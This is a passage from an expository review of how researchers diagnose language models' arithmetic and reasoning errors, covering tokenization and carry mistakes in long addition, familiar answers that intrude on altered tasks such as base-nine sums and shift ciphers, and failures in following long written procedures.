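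The probes gave clearer results. At the equals sign, a probe could read all three digits of the answer from networks that had to write them as one token, but only the first digit to be written from networks that wrote one digit at a time. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits in their usual order, the first digit depended on carries from the right, and probes could then partly read the second digit too. Training doesn't directly reward a network that writes single digits for working out later digits early. The researchers suggest this might be why such models look only a short way ahead for carries, but they haven't tested it.

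The collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found may describe only how their models do small sums. Every number and answer in their study fitted in one token, so the models could not miss a carry between tokens or line up the tokens wrongly. A model that writes one digit at a time faces a different task. Jobanputra and colleagues found that accuracy at both addition and subtraction fell when they used numbers of up to three tokens. The models were still less accurate when the answer was negative, so at least that weakness persisted with longer numbers.

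Evidence from inside networks has the same limit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes two networks that learned six-digit addition. The one with three-digit tokens developed number features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, like the waves that Zhou and colleagues found. The other, which had a single token for most six-digit numbers, developed none.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic*, which Alex Bie and colleagues at Google published in February 2026, covers more recent commercial models and much longer numbers. They drew 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model to give only the sum. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a response if any number in it was the correct sum.

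Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made errors when it didn't run code or copied the result wrongly. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, though.

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers using two main definitions. A misalignment error is an answer whose first six or more digits match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456 = 679011, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins 567900 would count. An answer that repeats one of the two numbers doesn't count. There are 20 shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match one of the shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

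A wrong answer was counted as a close-carry error if its first wrong digit from the left was one too large and the column to its right added up to 9, or one too small and that column added up to 10. These totals include any incoming carry, so digits that add up to 8 make 9 with a carry.

| Model | Tokens for numbers | Share of errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits | 92.4% |
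| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three digits | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to three digits | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to three digits | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single digits | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single digits | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry definition, 8,081 fit only the misalignment definition, and 543 fit both. Some models also wrote runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the right one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

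The shares are high, but the close-carry definition is a much looser standard than Brown and VanLehn's because it ignores everything after the first wrong digit. For 256 + 142 = 398, it counts both 498 and 400, although the lookahead rule predicts only 498. Even so, coincidence would explain few of the matches. About 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so if a model's first wrong digit were always off by one, in a random direction and unrelated to the next column, about one error in ten would count.

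The misalignment definition is strict in a different way, because it requires the shift to appear from the start of the answer. If a model added the first 20 digits correctly and then misaligned the rest, its error would usually count as unexplained. This might account for some of the 37% of GPT-5's errors that neither definition covers.

The sizes of the shifts suggest that these errors depend on the tokenizer. Gemini and Gemma, which tokenize each digit separately, typically shifted a number by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted it by three. In each case the most common mistake was a shift of one token.

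GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three. At other lengths, each number ends in a token with only one or two digits. Bie and colleagues looked for the same three-digit pattern in the other models' misalignment errors and found it in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 but not in Gemini or Gemma.

This can't be the fault that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5, which depended on the answer being longer than the numbers. Two random numbers of the same length produce a longer answer about 60% of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three. But the length does affect how the input digits are grouped. When it is a multiple of three, grouping digits in threes from the left gives the same tokens as grouping from the right, so the token boundaries fall where commas would go.

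However, Bie and colleagues note that the models with single-digit tokenizers tended to make more misalignment errors overall. They suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep its place, and that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels some of the benefit. But all three single-digit models in the study came from Google, and the other three came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the difference may be due to something else in how the companies build their models.

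### Whether close carries fail independently

Bie and colleagues also tested whether close-carry errors behave like independent slips, with the same chance p of failing at each close carry and no errors in other columns. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long, and kept only those that the model solved or got wrong by a close-carry error. For each model, they set p to match its error rate on these sums, then compared the positions of its first errors with the geometric distribution expected from independent slips.

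The match was best for Gemma 3 27B and fairly good for most of the others. Several models failed less often at the last close carry than the law predicts. GPT-5 made only a handful of these errors at each position, so its results are weak evidence either way.

Raju and Netrapalli report that the same law fits poorly on their long tasks, which included addition. Both findings could be true because Bie and colleagues checked where errors fall in sums with one fixed number of close carries, but not whether p stays the same as sums get longer. In Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, a network's noise grows with the amount of text it has to attend to. The two numbers in a 75-digit sum take up about 150 digits before the answer begins, so the noise might change little while the model writes the answer but still be much greater than in a 20-digit sum.

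The choice of which sums to analyze also affects the diagnosis. Bie and colleagues left out misalignment errors, where a model most plainly attended to the wrong digits, and Raju and Netrapalli's theory describes this kind of failure. Raju and Netrapalli's formula had to account for every wrong answer. It failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where Bie and colleagues found that most of that model's errors were misalignments. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between algorithms, but misaligning digits more often at some lengths than others might look the same in a graph of accuracy.

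A further test of the law would be to estimate p from sums with 15 close carries and use it to predict accuracy on sums with fewer or more. If p were 2%, a model should avoid close-carry errors in about 90% of sums with 5 close carries and 55% of sums with 30. If the error rate per close carry rose with length, the longer sums would have more errors than predicted.

The fit also can't show whether a model works in columns or in tokens. Suppose a model with three-digit tokens handles carries inside a token perfectly but fails 6% of the time at a close carry between tokens. About 5 of the 15 close carries will fall between tokens, so the model will get about 73% of the sums right. A model that fails 2% of the time at each of the 15 will get about 74% right, and its first errors will be distributed in nearly the same way. Counting how many of Claude Opus 4.1's errors fall in the last digit of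 a token, as Singh and Strouse did for GPT-3.5, would distinguish the two models.

### A guess or a near miss

According to the lookahead rule, a model fails on close carries because it doesn't look far enough ahead and has to guess. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the model looks at all the digits but computes with noise. The researchers gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, which reads each digit as a separate token.

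For each digit of the answer, they calculated a "carry potential", the sum of the numbers formed by the digits to its right, divided by that digit's place value. In 256 + 142, the potential for the hundreds digit is (56 + 42)/100 = 0.98. The true carry is the whole-number part, 0. Wen and colleagues suppose that the network has a noisy version of this quantity and rounds it down, so noise that raised 0.98 to 1.01 would produce a false carry. Qwen's errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number.

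The two explanations make different predictions for 249 + 149, which also equals 398 and has a potential of 0.98. Its tens digits add up to 8, so a solver that looks one column ahead will always correctly rule out a carry. If noise is the cause, the model should fail on this sum about as often as on 256 + 142. Bie and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between the two sums, so their counts can't show which explanation is right. Someone with their data could sort the errors by whether the digits in the next column add up to 9 before any carry is added.

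In the lookahead study, Mistral 7B got the first digit right in all 100 sums where the ones column produced a carry and the tens digits added up to 8 or less. If the digits were random, the tens digits added up to exactly 8 in about 20 of those sums. Mistral would have missed about six of them if it had failed as often as it did on sums like 256 + 142. This is weak evidence for guessing over noise in Mistral. Wen and colleagues' results favour noise for Qwen, and different models may well fail for different reasons.

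*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on specially constructed sums. They were most accurate (97% to 100%) when a carry runs through every digit, and least accurate (66% to 74%) when the digits suggest a long chain of carries that doesn't happen. A solver that looks only one column ahead should have great trouble with long chains of carries, but sums with a carry through every digit may look so alike that a model can learn them as a special case.

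Multiplication gives different errors again, even in models with the same kind of tokens. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on 16,991 products. They fitted the noise model to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications, and it did worse than a constant error rate. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was off by an even number 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. The model seems to have computed whether the digit was odd or even without computing the digit itself.

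Gemma 4 E2B also reads single digits, but only 44.0% of its wrong tens digits were off by an even number, the rate expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that Llama 3.2 3B would also read one digit per token, and its errors didn't show the pattern either. Both models were right less than 30% of the time, so they may have been mostly guessing. Either way, giving each digit its own token doesn't determine which errors a model makes.

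### Controls

Adding commas to numbers is the simplest control for models with three-digit tokens. If a suspected bug disappears when commas regroup the digits from the right, it depended on how the number was tokenized. Commas can't regroup anything for a model that reads single digits, and they may introduce new errors. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did at least as well with comma-separated numbers as with plain ones, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse on formatted sums. A researcher should run the problems both ways and compare the wrong answers as well as the scores.

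Another control is to use only numbers that fill their tokens. Numbers whose length is a multiple of three do this without reformatting. Other numbers need leading zeros, so that 8302080 becomes 008302080 and divides into 008, 302 and 080. The answer may still have an extra digit, so the researcher should either avoid such sums or analyse them separately. Leading zeros are rare in ordinary text, and a model might ignore them or copy them wrongly. Similarly, when Singh and Strouse used separators to force grouping from the left, GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number.

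Putting a 1 in front of both numbers in the example also moves the token boundaries, without changing the original seven columns. The sum becomes 18302080 + 13529456 = 31831536. The numbers now divide into 183 020 80 and 135 294 56, and the answer into 318 315 36. The answer has as many digits as each number, so each of its tokens matches one pair of input tokens. A bug in the ten-thousands column would still give a wrong fourth digit, but the fault that Singh and Strouse found should disappear.

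For an open model, the researcher can switch the tokenizer or put spaces between digits. The model may have seen few numbers in that form, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. For example, when Hugging Face switched Llama 3 to a tokenizer that reads single digits, the model's accuracy fell quickly after a few digits. Training several networks that differ only in their tokenizer avoids this problem, but those networks will usually be much smaller than the model the researcher wants to diagnose.

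Companies don't always publish how their tokenizers handle numbers, but researchers can sometimes work it out from token counts. Bie and colleagues found that Anthropic's token-counting tool reported one more token for Claude Opus 4.1 with every three digits they added, while Google's tool reported one more for Gemini 2.5 with every digit. Yet Baeumel and colleagues found that only 11 of 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 mentioned how the models divided numbers into tokens. Another 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

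## Familiar answers that intrude when the task is changed

Adding commas or leading zeros changes how a sum looks to a model but not the arithmetic. A researcher can also do the reverse, keeping the steps of a task but changing a convention, such as the number base or the starting squares of the chess pieces. A solver with a general algorithm should still get the right answer because the steps are the same, but one that has learned only the usual version may keep giving that version's answer. Such an answer, wrong for the altered task but right for the familiar one, is a default intrusion.

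### Adding in base nine

Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine. To work out 47 + 38, a solver adds 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six ones, so it writes 6 and carries 1. The next column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86. The table compares this procedure with four faulty ones.

| Candidate | 23 + 45 | 47 + 38 | 27 + 62 | 58 + 67 |
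|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct base-nine addition | 68 | 86 | 100 | 136 |
| Add in decimal as usual | 68 | 85 | 89 | 125 |
| Add in base nine, drop the carry from the ones | 68 | 76 | 80 | 126 |
| Add in base nine, carry only when a column goes past nine | 68 | 86 | 89 | 136 |
| Convert to decimal, add, forget to convert back | 62 | 78 | 81 | 114 |

The sum 23 + 45 can't show whether a model asked to add in base nine has used base ten instead, because no column reaches nine and the answer is 68 in both bases. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base nine are like this.

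For 47 + 38, the right answer, the decimal default and the dropped-carry answer all differ. But the default is only one less than the right answer, so a model that often misses by one could produce it without adding in decimal. For 27 + 62 the gap is 11, but a solver that adds in base nine and waits too long to carry also writes 89, the default answer. The sum 58 + 67 avoids both problems, since its default answer is 11 away from the right one and no other procedure in the table produces it.

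### Reasoning or reciting

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, set the pattern for this kind of test. They altered eleven tasks and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on both the original and altered versions. The arithmetic task had 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. For the unfamiliar bases, they kept a problem only if its answer differed from the decimal one.

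The table shows four of the tasks, with GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step. (Another of the eleven, logic problems whose premises contradict common sense, belongs with the reasoning errors in the next section.)

| Task | Altered convention | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
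| Work out what a program prints | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73% | 25% | 91% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |

A model might fail the altered version because it misunderstood the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked a simpler question about each new rule, which they called a comprehension check. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, but a model that ignored the instruction would say 19.

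Half of the 200 questions in this check used numbers ending in 0, and the number after 30 is 31 in any base, so a model that ignored the base would score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%, so there is little sign that either used the rule. GPT-4 scored 90%, but if it got the easy half right, it got only 80 of the 100 questions that depend on the base. That is still far better than it did on the sums. The gap between the check and the sums was even larger for GPT-3.5 in base eight, where it scored 96.5% on the check but only 8% on the sums when it answered directly.

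Wu and colleagues' results tables give accuracies but not how many of the wrong answers in base nine were the decimal answer. If nearly all of them were, GPT-4's error was as consistent as any child's, and if few were, it had some other trouble with base nine. Wu and colleagues released the models' responses, so someone could still count them.

Some of their other results do suggest that familiar answers intruded. In the room task, when north became south and east became west, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 9% of rooms with step-by-step working and 6% without. Random placement would succeed in about 17%. Scores below chance suggest that GPT-4 favoured particular wrong answers, probably the coordinates that would be correct under the usual compass.

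The drawing task gives better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked for code that draws an object upside down or on its side, turned the result back, and had people judge it. The orientation had to be right only for objects with a normal way up, such as a house, so a drawing of any other object could pass even if GPT-4 had failed to turn it. Asking for the object on its side lowered GPT-4's success from 76% to 70% for objects without a normal way up, and from 93% to 21% for objects with one. Many of the failures were probably upright drawings, like the house and penguin shown in the paper. The paper also shows a cake and a unicorn that GPT-4 drew badly after the change, which is a different kind of error.

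### Likely sentences in place of right ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that, because language models learn by predicting text, they should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even if the steps are no harder. They also predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was unlikely text, even if the task had only one correct answer.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back 13 places. The same procedure works for all 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common on the internet than the others. Online forums use 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the simplest example.

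GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. A solver that moved letters back one place at a time and made occasional mistakes should do slightly better with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3.

GPT-4's wrong answers were fluent English, which is not what a familiar procedure would produce. If it had treated a shift of 12 as the more common 13, every letter would have come out one place too early, and "stay" would have become "rszx". When the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The comma is in the right place and the first four words have the right lengths, but few of the letters match. With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous lines, including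 the start of Hamlet's best-known speech.

A familiar kind of output can intrude, as well as a familiar procedure. McCoy and colleagues tested this by taking ordinary sentences and changing one word to a similar word that made little sense, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" They then encoded the sentences with a shift of 13. When decoding them, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the likelier word, here "own", more often than the correct one. As with the diagnostic items used for subtraction, the researchers could predict the particular wrong answer in advance, not just that the model would fail.

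Another altered task in the same study shows why it matters to look at the answers. GPT-4 got 33% of problems right when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In the example McCoy and colleagues print, the input is 328, so the altered formula gives 490.2 and the temperature formula gives 622.4. GPT-4 wrote 457.6, which is far from 622.4 but close to 459.2, the result of 328 × 7/5 without the added 31. One example can't establish a bug, but this error is clearly not a default intrusion.

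In Pig Latin, by contrast, the familiar answer intruded on some words but not others. Speakers usually add "-way" or "-ay" to words that begin with a vowel, but McCoy and colleagues asked for "-say". In one sentence, GPT-4 used the familiar "-ay" for "in" and "of", writing "inay" and "ofay", but correctly wrote "artsay" for "art", so the instruction had some effect.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) repeated many of these tests with OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. It did substantially better than the older models but still showed the same patterns. This result may not hold for current models.

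### Separating probability, memory and noise

When a model fails on a shift cipher with a rare shift, the cause could be an unlikely answer, an unfamiliar task or too many steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to measure these separately. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter strings, some of them common words and others nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 wrote out its decoding one letter at a time, it decoded 32% of the strings on average across all shifts, compared with zero at most shifts when it didn't.

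They analysed GPT-4's results with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a right answer while the others stay fixed. The factors included the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text, how often the shift appears on the internet, and the number of steps needed for each letter. Moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward 1, so a shift of n needs the smaller of n and 26 − n steps.

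The number of steps, how common the cipher is and the probability of the answer all clearly affected how accurately GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which is consistent with each step having some chance of error, since letters can be shifted in either direction and a shift of 25 takes only one step. A shift of 13 needs the most steps, yet accuracy jumped there, which suggests that GPT-4 had memorised something about this common cipher. At that shift it decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable.

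The regression predicts only whether an answer is right, so it would treat a systematic error as noise. Prabhakar and colleagues also looked at the individual letters and found that part of the apparent noise was systematic. A shift of 20 turns "s" into "m". The shortest way to decode it is to move 6 places forward, but GPT-4 sometimes moved 6 places backward and wrote "g". For shifts of 20 to 23, its letters clustered around the right answer and around the letter reached by taking the short route in the wrong direction.

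They also compared the letters in GPT-4's working with its final answer. The table gives counts out of 100 strings in each row.

| Shift | Correct answer | All letters right in the working | Of these, final answer wrong | Some letters wrong in the working | Of these, final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probable | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 |
| 4 | Improbable | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 |
| 13 | Probable | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 |
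| 13 | Improbable | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 |

In the second row, GPT-4 worked out every letter correctly for 21 strings but then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that works out S, T, A, Z and then writes STAY. The same bias towards likely words also turned 34 of the 74 faulty workings in the first row into correct answers. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 corrected even more faulty workings, perhaps because it could also recall a memorised answer directly from the coded word.

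### Five-legged pumas

Default intrusion also happens with pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered one detail of familiar things, producing a puma with five legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes and a chessboard with an extra row. They asked five models, three of them reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro), to count the legs, stripes or rows. All five got every question right on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the familiar number.

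The 76% is a share of all answers, and a diagnosis needs the share of errors. Vo and colleagues report the share of errors for only one of their seven tasks, but their averages allow an estimate for the others. In the five tasks with well-known subjects (animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards), the models were right about 9% of the time and gave the familiar answer about 82% of the time, so the familiar answer accounts for about 90% of the errors. The missing minus sign explained a similar share of errors in the OLMo 2 models.

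The estimate leaves out a set of optical illusions, because the familiar answer was right for the half of those pictures that were unaltered. It also leaves out the task for which Vo and colleagues report a share of errors, 56%. That task used grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have remembered them. The models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested, so a default can also come from the problem itself.

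Undercounting could produce some of the same answers. Every altered animal had one extra leg, so a model that overlooked a leg would give the familiar number. But undercounting can't explain all the results, because the models also tended to give the familiar answer for flags and game boards, where the researchers sometimes removed a star, stripe or row instead of adding one.

Vo and colleagues also tried two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, and found similarly poor results. The more reasoning o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 wrote before answering, the less often they gave the familiar number, but their accuracy rose only to about 40% and then fell. On 36% of the questions, o3 wrote no reasoning.

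### No procedure, or one that loses to habit

People make default intrusions too. In early January, many write the previous year in dates even though they know what year it is. Similarly, a network that writes 85 for 47 + 38 in base nine might be able to add in base nine but give the more familiar base-ten answer, or it might have no procedure for base nine.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain how a habit could win. For a coded message, the rule says

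P(answer given message) ∝ P(message given answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the message, and the second is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. If a model decoded perfectly, only the right answer would fit and the second factor wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that its decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 1,000 to 1, but "a bridge of their own" is 100,000 times as likely as "a bridge of their owl". The combined odds are 100 to 1 in favour of "own". If the decoding improved until it favoured "owl" by 10 million to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' answers should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

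On this view, the rate of intrusions depends on how reliable the procedure is relative to how strong the habit is. A high rate can come from a poor procedure or from a good one combined with a very strong habit. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that one model can both reason and recite, partly because problems that were harder in the usual version also tended to be harder in the altered one.

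The best evidence that a model lacks a general procedure is uneven performance across altered versions of a task. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 82% of sums right in base eight and 23% in base nine. The habit of adding in decimal should interfere about equally with both, so a general procedure that habit sometimes overrides would not explain the gap. Learning each base separately would explain it, because base eight is more common in text. The same reasoning applies to the ciphers, where GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

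Prabhakar and colleagues found some of the best evidence for the other explanation. When they replaced the letters with numbers and kept the steps the same, GPT-4 solved the task almost perfectly. It could therefore do the shifting, although the number version also removes the need to know each letter's place in the alphabet. The 14 improbable strings that GPT-4 decoded correctly and then changed are stronger evidence, because it had already written the right letters.

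When GPT-4 worked step by step, adding worked examples to the prompt also raised its accuracy in base-nine addition, from 39% with no examples to 48% with one and 88% with sixteen. A model with no ability to add in other bases would be unlikely to improve so quickly. But the sixteen examples might have taught GPT-4 a procedure as well as prompting it to use one it already had, and 88% is still well below its 99.9% in decimal.

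The evidence from pictures is mixed. Probes could read the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the part of the network that processes the image, so the information was available even if the rest of the network didn't use it. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the pictures, familiar answers fell from 76% to 35% and accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, so much of the error came from recognising the subject. In two families of open models, the larger versions gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones, which fits a strong habit better than a missing ability.

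But 38% is a poor score, so the models were also bad at counting. Telling them to check their answers or to rely only on the image barely helped. A person who had assumed that a puma has four legs would probably notice the fifth when told to look again. People answering under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on these pictures.

A researcher could apply the idea of the number version to base nine by keeping the steps and removing the decimal-looking notation. The base-nine sum 47 + 38 becomes a question about eggs in boxes of nine. Someone with 4 full boxes and 7 loose eggs gets 3 more boxes and 8 more eggs, which makes 8 full boxes and 6 loose eggs. If a model solves the egg problems but gives the decimal answer, 85, to the written sum, it has a procedure that works for groups of nine, but the decimal habit overrides it. If it fails at both, the habit can't be the whole explanation.

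## Errors in multi-step reasoning and written working

When GPT-4 decoded ciphers one letter at a time, its written working revealed two kinds of error. In some wrong answers it had decoded a letter incorrectly, and in others it had decoded every letter correctly but then written a more probable word instead. Researchers couldn't have distinguished these errors using the final answers alone. Written working lets them check each step, so they can begin the diagnosis where the solution first went wrong.

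### Finding the first wrong step

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) checks whether each number in a model's working is correct and whether it follows from the numbers the model used to get it. For 7 × 49, the school method gives 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28, 28 + 6 = 34 and the answer 343. The last two rows of the table show two ways a model might continue after writing 24 for 7 × 4.

| Step | Right value? | Follows from the numbers used? | Kind of error |
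|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 = 63 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 7 × 4 = 24 | No | No | Local |
| 24 + 6 = 30 | No | Yes | Propagation |
| 24 + 6 = 34 | Yes | No | Restoration |

Only the local error needs a slip or a bug to explain it. The propagation error is evidence that the model can add, since 24 and 6 do make 30. The restoration error is odd because 34 is the right total but not the sum of 24 and 6, so the model must have reached it in some other way.

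The scheme has no category for a new mistake made with a number that was already wrong, such as 24 + 6 = 31, so counting only local errors will miss some slips. Dziri and colleagues also mark a value as wrong if it doesn't appear in their reference solution, which would penalise a model that used another valid method, such as 7 × 50 − 7. Checking each step's own arithmetic avoids this problem.

Next, the researcher sorts the first errors by type of step. Suppose a model makes 300 first errors, and additions account for half of the steps it attempted up to those errors. If it slips equally often on all types of step, about 150 of the errors should be in additions. If 280 are, something is wrong with how it adds, and the researcher can check whether the wrong totals share a pattern, such as a missing carry. If they do, the fault is probably a bug, but if the totals are wrong in many different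 ways, the model may just slip more often when it adds.

### Following a procedure that the prompt spells out

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models the procedure to follow, so the researchers knew which steps the model was supposed to take. Each problem supplied two numbers and a list of simple calculations on them and on earlier results. One of their five-step procedures, applied to 10 and 7, goes like this:

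1. Add the two numbers (17).
2. Subtract the second number from that (10).
3. Divide the result by the second number (1.4286).
4. Multiply that by the result of step 1 (24.286).
5. Subtract the result of step 2 (14.286).

In a test of 15 models on procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with sampling off, a model's first answer was right on average 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% of the time with 95.

A single slip rate can't produce this curve. Accuracy of 63% on five steps implies a slip on about 9% of steps, and at that rate a model would get fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the 95-step procedures right. But the curve is an average over models and operations that differ greatly. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division, and several models stayed accurate at adding and subtracting even in long procedures.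 A constant slip rate might still hold for one model and one operation, but Panda and colleagues would have to fit each curve separately to find out.

They describe several ways in which long procedures go wrong, and these call for different diagnoses.

**Missing answers** count as neither slips nor bugs in the arithmetic, because there is no answer to compare with a candidate algorithm's. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points and accuracy fell by 43, so wrong answers must account for at least about 18 points of the drop in accuracy.

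OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often gave a premature answer, very early in the response and without writing out the steps. Errors in these answers reflect how the model calculates without written working, not how it follows a written procedure. An answer near the start of a response isn't always premature, though, because some models wrote out every step, gave the answer and then carried on writing at length.

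**Under-executed traces**, in which a model writes fewer steps than the procedure has, could be slips, bugs or not errors at all. A model that occasionally skips a line has slipped. A model that always stops after the same number of steps has a bug, and its answer should be the result of the step where it stopped. A model may also do several steps correctly on one line, which is not an error. As the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of responses with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 54 for Qwen3-4B.

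Panda and colleagues conclude that errors in long procedures come mainly from incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic. They base this on the number of steps in each response, which doesn't show where the first error occurred. The prompt may also have caused some of the missing steps, because it included instructions both to show all intermediate steps clearly and to output only the tagged answer.

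Wrong answers could supply better evidence, because different faults give different results. For the example above:

| What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Follows every step | 14.286 |
| Stops one step early | 24.286 |
| Subtracts the result of step 3 instead of step 2 | 22.857 |
| Rounds each result to two decimal places | 14.31 |

The third row matters because models did worse when steps referred further back. Average accuracy fell by about 24 points when a step could use any of the previous seven values instead of only the most recent. A plausible cause is that the models used the wrong earlier value, and the researchers could check this by recomputing each wrong answer with the neighbouring values.

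Rounding is a bug in the full sense because it is a small change to the procedure that has the same kind of effect every time. Panda and colleagues compared answers to three decimal places, so a model that rounded as it went would often fail on division but rarely on addition, where the inputs had at most three decimal places. This might explain part of the gap between the operations. Some multiplication answers also exceeded 10^100, where a sensible approximation would be marked wrong. The program that computed the reference answers skips any step that causes an error, such as division by zero, so it can return the result of an earlier step as the correct answer.

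Models almost never corrected a wrong answer later in the same response, although Panda and colleagues list self-correction among the things that happen in failed responses. Accepting any answer in the response instead of only the first raised accuracy by about 0.03 points. This measure would miss a model that caught a mistake in its working before it gave any answer.

### Fragments of solutions seen before

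In the influential paper *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues argued that language models fail on long solutions because they match pieces of a problem to pieces of solutions in their training data, without learning the general procedure. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing the non-adjacent numbers in a list that have the largest sum.

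GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the working. To test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused the failures, they also trained a smaller model, GPT-2-XL, with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit multiplications, although its training had included problems of that size.

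Their most useful idea for diagnosis is a way to predict which parts of a wrong answer will be right. It measures how much of the uncertainty about one output digit, Y, disappears when a solver knows some of the input digits, X:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The result is 1 if X fully determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. The table gives values for three-digit multiplication.

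| Digit of the answer | Input digits known | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Last digit of both numbers | 1.00 |
| Last | Last digit of one number | 0.22 |
| First | First digit of both numbers | 0.79 |
| Second | First digit of both numbers | 0.09 |
| Second to last | Last digit of both numbers | 0.10 |

No pair of input digits scores above 0.01 on this measure for the two middle digits of the answer. A model that relies on shortcuts should therefore often get the ends of an answer right even when the whole answer is wrong, and Dziri and colleagues found that models did. Deng and colleagues later measured accuracy digit by digit and found the same U-shaped pattern. In the number-choosing task, the measure predicted that the decision about the first number in the list would be among the easiest, and it was for all the models Dziri and colleagues analysed.

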